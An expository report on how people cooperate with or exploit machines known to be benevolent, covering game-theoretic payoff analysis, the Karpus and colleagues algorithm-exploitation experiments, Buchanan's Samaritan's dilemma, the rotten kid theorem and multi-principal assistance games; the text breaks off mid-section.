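# Cooperation between people and machines known to be benevolent, in mixed-motive situations

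## The games, and what it means for a machine to be known as benevolent

A driver may well have a conflict of interest with somebody else's self-driving car, though she has none with her own navigation app. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) gives a traffic example. A broken-down truck has narrowed the road, and two cars reach the gap at the same moment. If both slow down, both get through safely. A driver who expects the other to slow down can push on instead and force the other to brake. If both push on, both have to stop, and they lose more time than they would have lost by slowing down.

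Now suppose the oncoming car has no human driver, and everybody knows it is programmed to give way. The driver might slow too, because she no longer risks being the only one to hold back, or she might push on, because she no longer risks a standstill. So knowing that a machine is benevolent could lead people to cooperate with it or to take advantage of it.

The question also arises outside traffic. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with human vendors for Walmart. It also cites road studies in which human drivers deny automated vehicles the right of way at junctions more often than they deny it to other people. In both settings the machine works for someone else, and the person facing it can gain at its owner's expense.

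### Mixed motives and social dilemmas

Game theorists describe an interaction by listing the players, their options, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts these games by how far the payoffs agree. At one extreme is pure common interest, where whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the other's. At the other is pure conflict, as in chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. All the games in between are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and only rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest.

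Dafoe and colleagues use "cooperative AI" for research meant to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Researchers in this field take everyone's preferences as given and study how parties who want different things can still reach good outcomes together, whereas alignment researchers try to give a machine the preferences its user intends.

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each party can gain by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. Cooperating means choosing the option that serves mutual benefit, and defecting means choosing the one that serves only oneself. Slowing down at the narrowed road is cooperation, and pushing on is defection. Neither term implies a moral judgment, and both apply to software as well as to people.

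A player's best response is the choice that gives her the highest payoff, given what she expects the other player to do. If defecting is the best response to everything the other player might do, a player who cares only about her own payoff doesn't need to predict what the other will do. In other games, her best response depends on her prediction, so her beliefs about the machine matter a great deal.

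### Four games

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used four standard games to study how people treat cooperative machines. Each participant, recruited online in the United States, played one game once, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. Each point was worth two cents, so the best possible result, 100 points, paid a bonus of two dollars. In the three tables below, the first number in each cell is the participant's payoff and the second is the partner's.

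**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| **Participant defects** | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 100 points by defecting and 70 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 30 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore the best response either way, by 30 points. The partner faces the same payoffs, so two players who both reason this way get 30 each, when they could have had 70 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses the now customary names for the four payoffs: temptation (here 100), reward (70), punishment (30) and the "sucker" payoff (0). Any game that ranks them in that order is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The narrowed road is one, as long as both sides lose only time when neither yields.

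**Chicken**

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| **Participant defects** | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

If two drivers who both push on would collide instead of stopping, the game becomes Chicken. Mutual defection is now the worst outcome for both. The best response to a partner who cooperates is still to defect, for 100 instead of 70, but the best response to a partner who defects is to give in and take 20 instead of nothing. Because each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, a confident prediction of the partner's choice helps a player earn more. Low cooperation in Chicken is therefore not a sign of distrust, since someone who expected a reckless partner would have reason to yield.

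**Stag Hunt**

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | 100, 100 | 0, 50 |
| **Participant defects** | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a fable that goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each player does best by matching the partner's choice, so a player who trusts her partner to hunt stag has no reason to defect by hunting hare. This makes the game a social dilemma only in a loose sense. Karpus and colleagues used it to check whether participants mainly wanted to beat the machine. A participant who defects against a cooperator gives up 50 points but finishes ahead, 50 to 0. Someone who mainly wanted to win might accept that trade, but someone who wanted the most money would not.

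**Trust**

| First player | Second player | Payoffs (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | Has no choice to make | 30, 30 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 70, 70 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 100 |

In the Trust game, the players move in turn. The first can stop at a safe 30 points each or hand the decision to the second, who then picks between 70 each and 100 for herself alone. Her best response is to take the 100. A first player who foresees this will stop, and both will end up with 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the structure to David Hume's story of two farmers who could help each other with the harvest on successive days. Neither trusts the other to return the favour, and both lose their crops. The first player needs trust to cooperate, while the second needs something more like fairness, because she already knows what her partner has done.

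The second number in these tables may not mean as much as the first when the second player is a machine. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of more than 160 experiments and found that they differed drastically in what happened to the machine's payoff and in what participants were told about it. Some experiments have a human beneficiary, a person who receives the money the machine earns. In others, nobody receives the machine's 70 points, so a participant who takes them makes no one poorer.

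All four games above were one-shot, meaning that a player plays only once with a given partner. In a repeated game, the same two partners play several rounds, and each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. A game with several rounds is still one-shot if the partner changes every round. Wang and colleagues, for example, had people play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but everyone knew they would have a new partner in each round, so nobody could build a relationship with one partner.

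Repeating the game does not necessarily remove the dilemma in theory. Participants in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* played 20 rounds, and strictly self-interested players should still defect in every one. The last round is in effect a one-shot game, so both players should defect in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In practice, people often cooperate anyway. Karpus and colleagues chose one-shot play because it removes concern for reputation. A person who defects in a single anonymous encounter might expect the machine to defect, or might expect it to cooperate and want to profit from that. The experimenters can distinguish these cases by asking what she expects.

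### What "benevolent" can mean

In this report, a benevolent agent is one that gives weight to the other party's payoff as well as, or instead of, its own. In the experiments and in public debate, "known to be benevolent" refers to several kinds of knowledge, and a self-interested person can use each kind differently.

Sometimes a machine known to be benevolent is an unconditional cooperator, meaning that it cooperates whatever the other party does. Wang and colleagues built something very close to this using an LLM agent, a software agent whose messages and choices come from a large language model. They instructed it to adopt a cooperative persona and assist its human partner. It cooperated almost every time and kept the promises it made in conversation before each game. A person who knows that a machine is like this can predict that it will cooperate whatever she does.

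A machine can also value the other party's payoff and still refuse to cooperate. Wang and colleagues gave another set of agents a "fair" persona, which put slightly more weight on the agent's own interest than on the joint interest. These agents generally cooperated but sometimes defected after agreeing to cooperate. Human annotators who read the agents' reasoning attributed most of these breaches to aversion to risk or to unequal outcomes. Knowing that a machine is fair in this way therefore tells a person roughly which outcomes it favours, but she still has to work out how it will act in a given case.

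Caring about the other side's payoff is different from conditional cooperation. A conditional cooperator cooperates only as long as the other party does. That is a rule about conduct, and a company could write it into a machine purely to protect its own profits. An agent that cares about the other side's payoff may or may not follow such a rule.

A machine may also seem benevolent because it has just visibly cooperated. In the Trust game, the second player has seen her partner pass up a safe 30 points. She has learned about one act, from which she may or may not infer a lasting disposition. Even the act is ambiguous, because a first player who expects a fair return expects to earn 70 points by cooperating instead of 30, so self-interest could explain the choice.

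Karpus and colleagues designed a game called Reciprocity to remove that ambiguity. The first player decides whether to stop or go on. If she goes on, the second player can either stop or hand the final decision back to her. The second player may lose money by handing it back, and cannot earn more than she would have by stopping. The first player then chooses between a dollar for each player and two dollars for herself with nothing for her partner. It is hard to explain handing the decision back as anything but kindness, or taking both dollars as anything but a choice to exploit that kindness.

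### Told, expected, observed

A machine can also become known as benevolent in different ways. People may be told that it is, expect it to be without being told, or see it act benevolently. Those who are told may not believe it.

The 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues has "benevolent AI" in its title, but its participants were never told that the AI was benevolent. In the main experiments, the instructions described software being developed to be sensitive to outcomes much as people are, and to consider the points both sides could earn. The description was accurate, since the experimenters had set the AI to cooperate as often as human players had in the same game. In some later rounds of the study, they left the description out. They then asked participants to predict the partner's choice and rate their confidence from 50% (a random guess) to 100% (certainty). Goodwill in these experiments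 was therefore something people expected or, in the case of the second player in Trust and the first player at the end of Reciprocity, had already seen.

Wang and colleagues also kept their labels neutral. Participants in the main setting learned that their partners were "intelligent machines", but not whether the machines had a cooperative, fair or selfish persona. Any beliefs they formed about the machines' intentions came from the messages and the results of earlier rounds.

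Karpus and colleagues warn that people could more easily decide to exploit AI if industry and legislators publicise it as benevolent by default. They may well be right, but the experiments behind this prediction studied expectation and observation, not announcements. People might not believe an announcement, or they might believe it so completely that a cautious guess about the machine becomes near certainty, which none of the instructions in these experiments were designed to produce.

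### Two ways of cooperating less with machines

This literature reports two similar findings, and the possible remedies depend on the difference between them. The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate with machines than with humans, whatever the reason. Algorithm exploitation is people's greater readiness to defect against a machine than against a human when they expect the other player to cooperate.

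Suppose that on the narrowed road, 70 of 100 drivers slow down when they meet a human-driven car, but only 50 of 100 do when they meet a driverless one. The machine penalty is 20 percentage points, but these figures alone don't establish the cause. It may be mistrust, where fewer drivers believed the driverless car would slow, and they held back for fear of being the only ones to cooperate. It may instead be algorithm exploitation, where drivers were just as sure that the driverless car would slow, but those who were sure pushed on more often than they would have with a human driver. It may also be a mixture of the two. People take advantage of considerate humans too, so algorithm exploitation refers only to how much more often they do it to machines.

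Researchers can separate these explanations only by recording what people expected. When Karpus and colleagues did so, exploitation explained their results better than mistrust did. In their review of the field, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) describe the penalty as a recurrent result and separately report that people are more willing to exploit machines. They suggest that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate and yet feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

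If mistrust causes the penalty, making a machine's goodwill better known should reduce it. If the cause is people exploiting machines, doing so could leave the penalty unchanged or increase it.

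## How known goodwill changes what pays for the other side

Suppose a person cares only about her own points and thinks the machine will cooperate with probability q. In each of the four games, she can work out what to do from the payoff table by multiplying each option's payoffs by their probabilities, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total.

### Best responses to a machine that will probably cooperate

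In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she expects 70q points from cooperating and 30 + 70q from defecting, so defecting earns her 30 more at every value of q. Greater confidence that the machine will cooperate raises both expected payoffs equally, so it gives her no reason to switch to cooperating.

In Chicken, if q is the chance that the machine cooperates, she expects 20 + 50q points from cooperating and 100q from defecting, so defecting earns her more once q exceeds 0.4. If she puts the chance at 30%, she expects 35 points from cooperating and 30 from defecting, so she cooperates. If the maker then convinces her that the chance is 90%, the figures become 65 and 90, so she does better by exploiting the machine, even though she is no more selfish than before.

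The same news has the opposite effect in the Stag Hunt. If q is the probability that the machine cooperates, cooperating by hunting stag brings her 100q on average, while defecting by hunting hare brings a certain 50. She therefore hunts hare when q is 30% and stag when it is 90%.

| Game | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting | Best response | Effect of defecting when q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
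| Prisoner's Dilemma | 70q | 30 + 70q | Defect at every q | Gains 30 |
| Chicken | 20 + 50q | 100q | Defect if q is above 0.4 | Gains 30 |
| Stag Hunt | 100q | 50 | Cooperate if q is above 0.5 | Loses 50 |

In all three games, a person who is certain of the machine's goodwill no longer fears being the only one to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, that fear was the only obstacle, so cooperation is now secure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation to take advantage of the machine is enough on its own to make the person defect. In Chicken, certainty also removes the fear of a crash, which was what kept the person from driving straight on.

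In the Trust game, a person who moves first compares a safe 30 points with an expected 70q, so handing over the decision gives her more points on average once q exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. The machine's reputation for fairness makes her more willing to cooperate. If she moves second, that reputation gives her no reason to turn down the 100 points.

### A machine that values the other side's payoff

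So far we have taken the person's q as given. One reason for it to be high is that the machine values her payoff. Let a be the machine's welfare weight, the number it multiplies her payoff by before adding it to its own. A selfish machine has a weight of 0, and one that values her payoff as much as its own has a weight of 1.

When the machine cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gives up 30 points and the person gains 70, whatever she does. If it gives her points a weight of a relative to its own, it gains 70a − 30 by cooperating rather than defecting, which is positive when a exceeds 3/7. Above that threshold cooperation is its dominant choice, meaning the best one against anything she might do. A person who knows this can defect and collect 100 points, leaving the machine with none. With a weight of one half, the machine values that outcome at 50, mutual defection at 45 (its own 30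 plus half of hers), and mutual cooperation at 105. It prefers mutual cooperation, but if she defects, it would still rather cooperate and be exploited than defect too.

The threshold is higher in Chicken. If the person pushes on, the machine will give way at any weight, since even a selfish player does better by giving way. If she gives way, the machine loses 30 points by cooperating and she gains 50, so cooperation becomes dominant only when the weight a exceeds 0.6.

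No welfare weight makes cooperation dominant in the Stag Hunt. If the person hunts hare, she gets 50 points whatever the machine does, so the machine would lose 50 points by cooperating and wouldn't help her. Goodwill does make the machine more willing to risk cooperating. A selfish machine must think she is at least 50% likely to cooperate, while one with a weight of 1 needs only 25%. But she can be sure of the stag only if she knows what the machine will do, and she may not be able to predict that from its values.

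People can have welfare weights too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a person facing a cooperative machine will cooperate in return if she gives its payoff a weight above 3/7. The calculations for a purely self-interested person therefore show when people have a selfish reason to take advantage of the machine, but not how many will do so.

### When a kind machine cannot threaten

Repeated play lets a machine protect itself, because it can respond in later rounds to what the person does in earlier ones. Suppose that after each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play another with probability δ. A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other side defects, then defects in every later round.

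Against such a partner, a person who always cooperates expects 70 points a round, or 70/(1 − δ) in total. If she defects now, she gets 100 points this round and 30 in each later round, or 100 + 30δ/(1 − δ) in total. Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperation yields at least as many points when 70 ≥ 100 − 70δ, or δ ≥ 3/7. At δ = 3/7 the game lasts only 1.75 rounds on average, so even a short relationship can be enough. The 3/7 appears again because cooperating in this game always lowers a player's own score by 30 points and raises the other player's by 70.

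A threat deters only if the person believes the machine will carry it out. Two selfish players can believe each other's threats to defect because mutual defection is the equilibrium of the one-shot game, meaning that each player's choice is the best response to the other's. These threats remain credible when the machine has a small welfare weight, which also makes it a more reliable partner by reducing its temptation to defect. A selfish machine needs a continuation probability of 3/7 to keep cooperating, but one with a weight of 0.2 needs only 1/4.

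Above a weight of 3/7, the threat no longer works. In the equilibrium of the one-shot game, the person now defects and the machine cooperates. Going back to that equilibrium after she misbehaves would reward her, because she would get 100 points a round instead of 70.

Economists identified this problem in families long before anyone applied it to machines. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argued that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayal, and that altruism often invites exploitation and can leave everyone worse off, including the selfish party. One reason they give is that an altruist may do something undesirable now to discourage exploitation later. For instance, a mother who expects her son to spend his money and ask her for more might lock her savings away where neither of them can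 make good use of them.

But the argument about the lost threat shows only that one particular punishment fails, and repeated games usually have many equilibria. In one of them, even a machine with a weight of 1 keeps a selfish person cooperating. Both sides normally cooperate. If the person defects, she must make amends in the next round by cooperating while the machine defects, so that it gets 100 points and she gets none. Then both go back to cooperating. If she refuses, the same requirement applies in the next round. If the machine cooperates when it should defect, she exploits it from then on.

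Defecting gains the person 30 points now but loses her 70 in the next round, so she cooperates if δ is at least 3/7. The machine would rather each of them got 70 points than collect 100 for itself. But if it were lenient, she would exploit it in every later round, and it values each of those rounds at 100 instead of 140. With a weight of 1 on her points, it collects as long as δ is at least 1/2.

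A well-meaning machine can therefore be firm if leniency would have bad enough consequences later. But exploitation in every round is also an equilibrium of the same game, and which equilibrium the players reach depends on what they expect of each other as well as on the payoffs. A designer could also program the machine to retaliate against exploitation, whatever its values.

### Doubt about what kind of player the machine is

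Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a little doubt about the other player can make cooperation possible between self-interested players, even when they know which round is the last. Without that doubt, backward induction, or reasoning back from the last round, seems to rule out cooperation. In their main model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

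Suppose the partner is in fact self-interested. Defecting against someone who has just cooperated would reveal this, since a tit-for-tat player never does it. Once both players knew, they would defect until the end. With many rounds left, the partner does better by acting like a tit-for-tat player. The doubtful player also gains by cooperating with somebody who behaves this way, even if she thinks it is probably an act. The reputation stops being worth keeping only near the end.

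Kreps and colleagues derived a bound on how long a self-interested player will keep imitating tit-for-tat. With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, the player is certain to keep imitating it while more than 67 rounds remain. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the imitation can stop only in the last 67. Kreps and colleagues described their bounds as loose, so it may well stop much later than that.

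In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model in an experiment, and it appeared to predict behaviour well.

A self-interested person will cooperate with a machine known to be benevolent only if she thinks it might retaliate when she defects. If she is certain that it will cooperate whatever she does, it has no reputation to protect, and she will defect in every round.

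Doubt about how much the machine enjoys cooperating isn't enough to sustain cooperation either. Kreps and colleagues also considered a player who might prefer to answer cooperation with cooperation, even in a single round. If the other player is known to be self-interested, she will defect in the last round whatever she believes. Her partner therefore can't expect mutual cooperation in that round, and cooperation unravels backward from there. If each player thinks the other might have this preference, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

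The same paper shows that cooperation survives even if the person knows that the machine isn't a tit-for-tat player, as long as the machine isn't sure that she knows. The machine will keep acting like one in case she believes it, and she will pretend to believe it because the act benefits her too. Cooperation breaks down only when the truth is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. A private suspicion that a machine never retaliates might therefore do little damage, but a public announcement by its maker could do much more.

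### The Samaritan and the rotten kid

In the games so far, both sides choose between the same two options, but often one party helps and the other decides how much to do for herself. In *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in the *Independent Review* in 2025), James Buchanan studied a helper, the Samaritan, and a recipient who can either work or stay idle. The recipient most wants help without working, but if no help is coming, she would rather work than go without.

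Buchanan described an active and a passive form of the dilemma. In the active form, the Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does, so the recipient stays idle. In the passive form, the Samaritan prefers to help only if the recipient is idle, so the recipient can get help by moving first and staying idle. The players in the passive form rank the outcomes as they do in Chicken, with helping and working as the cooperative choices. If the helper in Chicken has a welfare weight above 0.6, helping becomes its dominant choice, as in the active form.

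The Foundation for Economic Education recounts one of Buchanan's examples, in which a teacher hands back exams. Raising the mark of one student who complains is easiest that day but brings more complaints later. The way out is to refuse help and put up with the unpleasantness until people adjust, which takes what Buchanan called strategic courage. He made no assumption about why the helper, or Samaritan, helps. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to his model and finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show this courage. To reproduce his different versions of the dilemma, its model must also include the Samaritan's displeasure at helping somebody who gives nothing back.

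*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* finds that above a certain level of altruism the game does end in the outcome Buchanan feared, but that this outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. One could therefore object to calling it a dilemma, since both the Samaritan and the recipient are content. This objection may be right for a person who helps out of love, but it is less convincing for a machine that works for somebody else. In Chicken, the owner gets 20 points when the other side exploits the machine, instead of the 70 from mutual cooperation, and the machine's satisfaction does not compensate the owner.

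Goodwill can also make a selfish party behave well. Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, considered an altruist who shares income with a family member. As long as the altruist keeps giving, moving income from one to the other doesn't change what either consumes, because the altruist adjusts the gift to offset it. Only the family's total income matters. Becker's "rotten kid theorem" concludes that even a selfish child will do whatever raises the total, because her own consumption rises with it.

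The Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate the theorem if the machine has points to give away. Suppose it always cooperates, has 200 points in reserve, and after the game tops up the person's earnings until she has half of everything. If she cooperates, the total including the reserve is 340 and she ends with 170. If she defects, she takes 100 in the game, but the total is only 300 and the top-up brings her to 150, so she ends up 20 points worse off. With no reserve, the machine would have nothing left to give after she defected, and she would keep her 100. In this example, she does better by cooperating if the reserve is above 60 points.

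The machine in this example does what it thinks best with the money at the end. A selfish person who foresees this has an incentive to make the total as large as possible, even though the machine never threatens anyone.

Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, sets out a proof that needs three assumptions: the children care only about a single consumption good, the head of the family is rich enough to give something to every child in every case, and the head chooses to give each child more when total income rises. The theorem fails in models only slightly more realistic. If children also value leisure, and money is more enjoyable for someone with time to spend it, a child can take too much leisure in order to attract a larger gift. Other economists found that the theorem can also fail when people choose between spending now and later, or when a family faces an all-or-nothing choice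 such as whether to move.

*A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 1989) works out the general condition, called conditional transferable utility. Roughly, an extra dollar must add the same amount to every child's utility, whatever the children have done. Their actions may make money more or less useful to everybody, or directly please or annoy one another, but no action open to them may make a dollar add more to one child's utility than to another's. A child who can do that may gain by reducing the family's income, because the head will then give her more of what is left.

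The same kindness encourages idleness in Buchanan's model and good behaviour in Becker's. Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, traced the difference partly to the order of moves. The rotten kid theorem holds only if the altruist moves last, after seeing what the others have done, while the Samaritan does better by committing to a level of help before the others act. In Dijkstra's general model, the altruist can get her ideal outcome by moving last only if the selfish parties can't manipulate the price of their own payoffs. She can get it by moving first only if, at the margin, a selfish party's actions don't affect anyone else's payoff. A benevolent machine that always waits to see how much help people need moves last, which is safe only if people can't change how needy they are or appear.

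### Assistance games, and what happens when a second person arrives

Some AI alignment researchers have built goodwill into the definition of the game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which the robot receives the same payoff as the human, but only the human knows what she wants. The robot starts with probabilities over what that might be and updates them as it watches her. Researchers now usually call this kind of game an assistance game.

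With one human, there is no conflict of interest to exploit. If she misleads the robot, it will bring her things she doesn't want. Because they share a payoff, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, and the designer doesn't have to program either aim separately.

She still needs some strategy to make what she wants clear to the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a version in which the human and robot take turns, and the robot sees each of her actions before choosing its own. What it can infer from an action depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else. The robot learns little from seeing her reach for a mug if she would do the same for tea and for coffee, so she may do better to reach for the teapot when she wants tea.

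When a robot helps two people, they may act strategically by misstating their needs. Suppose a robot divides twelve hours of help a week between two neighbours, Ana and Ben. Each has a level of need between 1 and 4, and an extra hour is worth that number divided by the hours the person already receives. To do the most good in total, the robot should divide its time in proportion to need. Ana's true need is 2 and Ben's is 1, so if both are honest, she gets eight hours and he gets four.

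If Ben reports a need of 4 instead, he gets eight hours and Ana gets four. Whatever one of them reports, the other gets more hours by claiming greater need. Both therefore report 4, and the robot gives them six hours each. It can't tell from their reports who needs the help more, so two hours that should have gone to Ana go to Ben. Given their true needs, those hours are worth about 0.41 to Ben but would have been worth about 0.58 to Ana. The robot means equally well by both of them, but each can gain by misleading it because it gives more to whoever seems to need more.

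*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which one robot serves several people, its principals, whose preferences may differ widely. The robot learns what they want by watching them act, and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person wants the robot to favour her own preferences, so the game is no longer purely cooperative.

They showed that a person can easily steer a robot that learns from the average of several demonstrations. Suppose two people share a heating system, and one wants 20 degrees while the other has shown a preference for 24. If the first acts as though she wants 16, the average will be 20. With more people and more complicated behaviour, she can likewise work out which demonstration would move the average to her ideal. An ordinary optimisation program finds a suitable one quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation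 doesn't protect the robot.

Whether a person gains by distorting what she shows a machine depends on who else it serves. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) calculated one simulated person's best demonstration on a small grid in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, an earlier version of the work. She did best by showing what she liked when the other person's tastes overlapped with hers, but did better with a distorted demonstration when their tastes had nothing in common.

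Better averaging won't solve the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if a procedure turns several people's choices into one outcome, and everyone has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, then the procedure must either let one person choose from a fixed set of options, limit the possible outcomes to two, or pick at random between procedures of these kinds. Economists usually get around the theorem by restricting the preferences people can have or by charging them money for their influence. Fickinger and colleagues considered neither suitable for a robot that learns from ordinary behaviour.

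Their own remedy is to make lying reduce the liar's payoff. They call a mechanism "collegial" if people obtain a large enough share of their payoff through their own actions while the robot is watching. Someone who pretends to prefer 16 degrees then has to sit in a cold room. Let β be how much these direct consequences matter to her relative to the robot's later behaviour. If all payoffs are whole numbers from 0 up to some maximum M, honesty is always her best strategy once β exceeds M. For a single choice, this is because picking anything but her favourite loses her at least one unit, multiplied by β, and she could gain at most M by influencing the robot.

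For this guarantee to hold on a scale from 0 to 10, her own actions would have to matter more than ten times as much to her as the robot's. In a simulation on a grid, the strategic person had good reason to be honest only when β was above about 100. Total welfare rose significantly when β was that high.

Smaller losses from misrepresenting one's preferences still discourage it. Fickinger and colleagues worked out a case with three voters and three options, in which the option with the most votes wins and chance breaks ties. Each voter's values for the options are scaled to add up to 1. If one of the other two voters has backed a voter's second choice and the other has backed her third, voting for her favourite produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. She does better by voting for her second choice if it is worth more than that, which is true of one third of all possible sets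 of values. The share falls to one ninth if she also has to live with the option she votes for, and this matters to her as much as the final result.

The paper also discusses Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from its users' messages. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. They knew the system was learning from them, and they faced no consequences for sending extreme messages. The paper argues that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where writing such things has consequences.

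A robot may not learn enough about people's preferences even when they behave honestly. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option is best for the two together, with a total of 0.8, but neither will choose it if she is free to take her favourite. Fickinger and colleagues therefore proposed a procedure in which the robot rewards a person for an option only the first time she picks it. This encourages her to pick the options in order of preference, which reveals her whole ranking. The robot still doesn't learn exactly how strongly she prefers one option to another, and the procedure guarantees only a limit on how far the result falls short of the best possible.

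They regard the general problem of manipulation as open. Their remedy also works better when people do most of a task themselves and the robot adds to it. Someone who relies on the robot because she can't do the task herself can take few consequential actions for the robot to observe, and for her β is close to zero.

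## Experiments in which people could exploit a cooperative machine

People may cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they expect machines to cooperate and see an easy way to profit from that. Karpus and colleagues ran nine online experiments in 2019 and 2020 to find out which. They had some reason to suspect mistrust, since earlier research had found that people distrust forecasting algorithms even after seeing them predict better than they did themselves.

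The mistrust and exploitation hypotheses could both be partly true. The study was completed by 1,975 people. In the first eight experiments, participants made their own choice and predicted their partner's.

### Trust, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

The second player's choice in the Trust game is the clearest test, because she already knows her partner has passed up a safe 30 points. She can take 100 points and leave her partner nothing, or choose an equal split of 70 points each. Of the 73 people who faced a cooperative human, 55 chose the equal split, compared with only 26 of the 77 who faced a cooperative AI. Yet before they saw their partner's move, second players were about equally likely to predict cooperation from a human and from an AI.

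| Game and role | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

First players in the Trust game were as willing to hand the decision to an AI as to a human. Mistrust of the AI would have shown up here, because a first player who expects a selfish partner should take her 30 points and stop. She also cannot exploit anyone, since cooperating is in her own interest if she expects a fair return.

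In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players chose at the same time, so people could not be sure their partner would cooperate. They still cooperated less with an AI than with a human, by 13 percentage points in each game. In the published counts for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference was among people who expected their partner to cooperate. Of these, 42 of 59 cooperated with a human (71%) and 28 of 52 with an AI (54%). Among those who expected defection, about one in six cooperated with either partner (7 of 41 with a human and 8 of 49 with an AI).

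Mistrust may still have played a small part, because slightly fewer people expected cooperation from the AI than from a human. Of the people facing a human, 49% cooperated, compared with 36% of those facing the AI. If the people facing the AI had kept their own expectations but acted on them as people facing a human did, about 45% would have cooperated. By this estimate, lower expectations account for about 4 points of the 13-point gap and exploitation for the other 9.

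Of the people who expected their partner to cooperate in Chicken, 73% cooperated with a human and 57% with an AI. People's predictions were similar for both kinds of partner, and so was their confidence in those predictions. This matters because greater confidence in the AI's cooperation would have led people to defect more often even if they were no more willing to exploit an AI than a human.

These experiments also hint that being certain of a partner's goodwill makes people less cooperative when the partner is a machine, but not when it is a human. A second player in Trust who has seen her partner cooperate chooses between the same payoffs as a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who only expects cooperation. Among second players who had predicted cooperation and then saw it, 35% cooperated with an AI, compared with 54% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a human partner, the figures were 80%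 and 71%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different people, and a person may feel differently about a partner who has taken a risk on her.

### The Stag Hunt and the wish to win

Someone who defects against a cooperator in these games earns more points and finishes ahead, so the results so far could come from a wish to beat machines. In the Stag Hunt, a player who finishes ahead of a cooperator earns 50 fewer points, worth a dollar, than by cooperating. People who mainly wanted the money would therefore cooperate with the AI about as often as with a human.

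Most people cooperated with both the AI and the human. The 6-point gap in the table is small enough to be due to chance. Among people who expected cooperation, 7 of 79 defected against the AI and 2 of 82 against a human. Karpus and colleagues attribute even this difference to people being less confident in their predictions about the AI.

A strong wish to win therefore can't be the main explanation, but a mild one might still have led some people to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where beating a cooperative machine paid 60 cents instead of costing a dollar. People's written reasons also suggest that they regarded the two kinds of partner differently, even when they cooperated with both. Across these games, people who cooperated with an AI were more likely to mention their own interest, while those who cooperated with a human were more likely to mention mutual benefit.

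### Changing the description of the AI

The instructions in the main experiments compared the AI's sensitivity to outcomes with that of people, which might have encouraged participants to expect humanlike cooperation. In 2020, Karpus and colleagues therefore had another 422 people play Trust and 214 play Chicken with an AI introduced differently. Half read that the AI's earnings would go to an institution it represented, and the other half read nothing about how the AI had been designed to reason.

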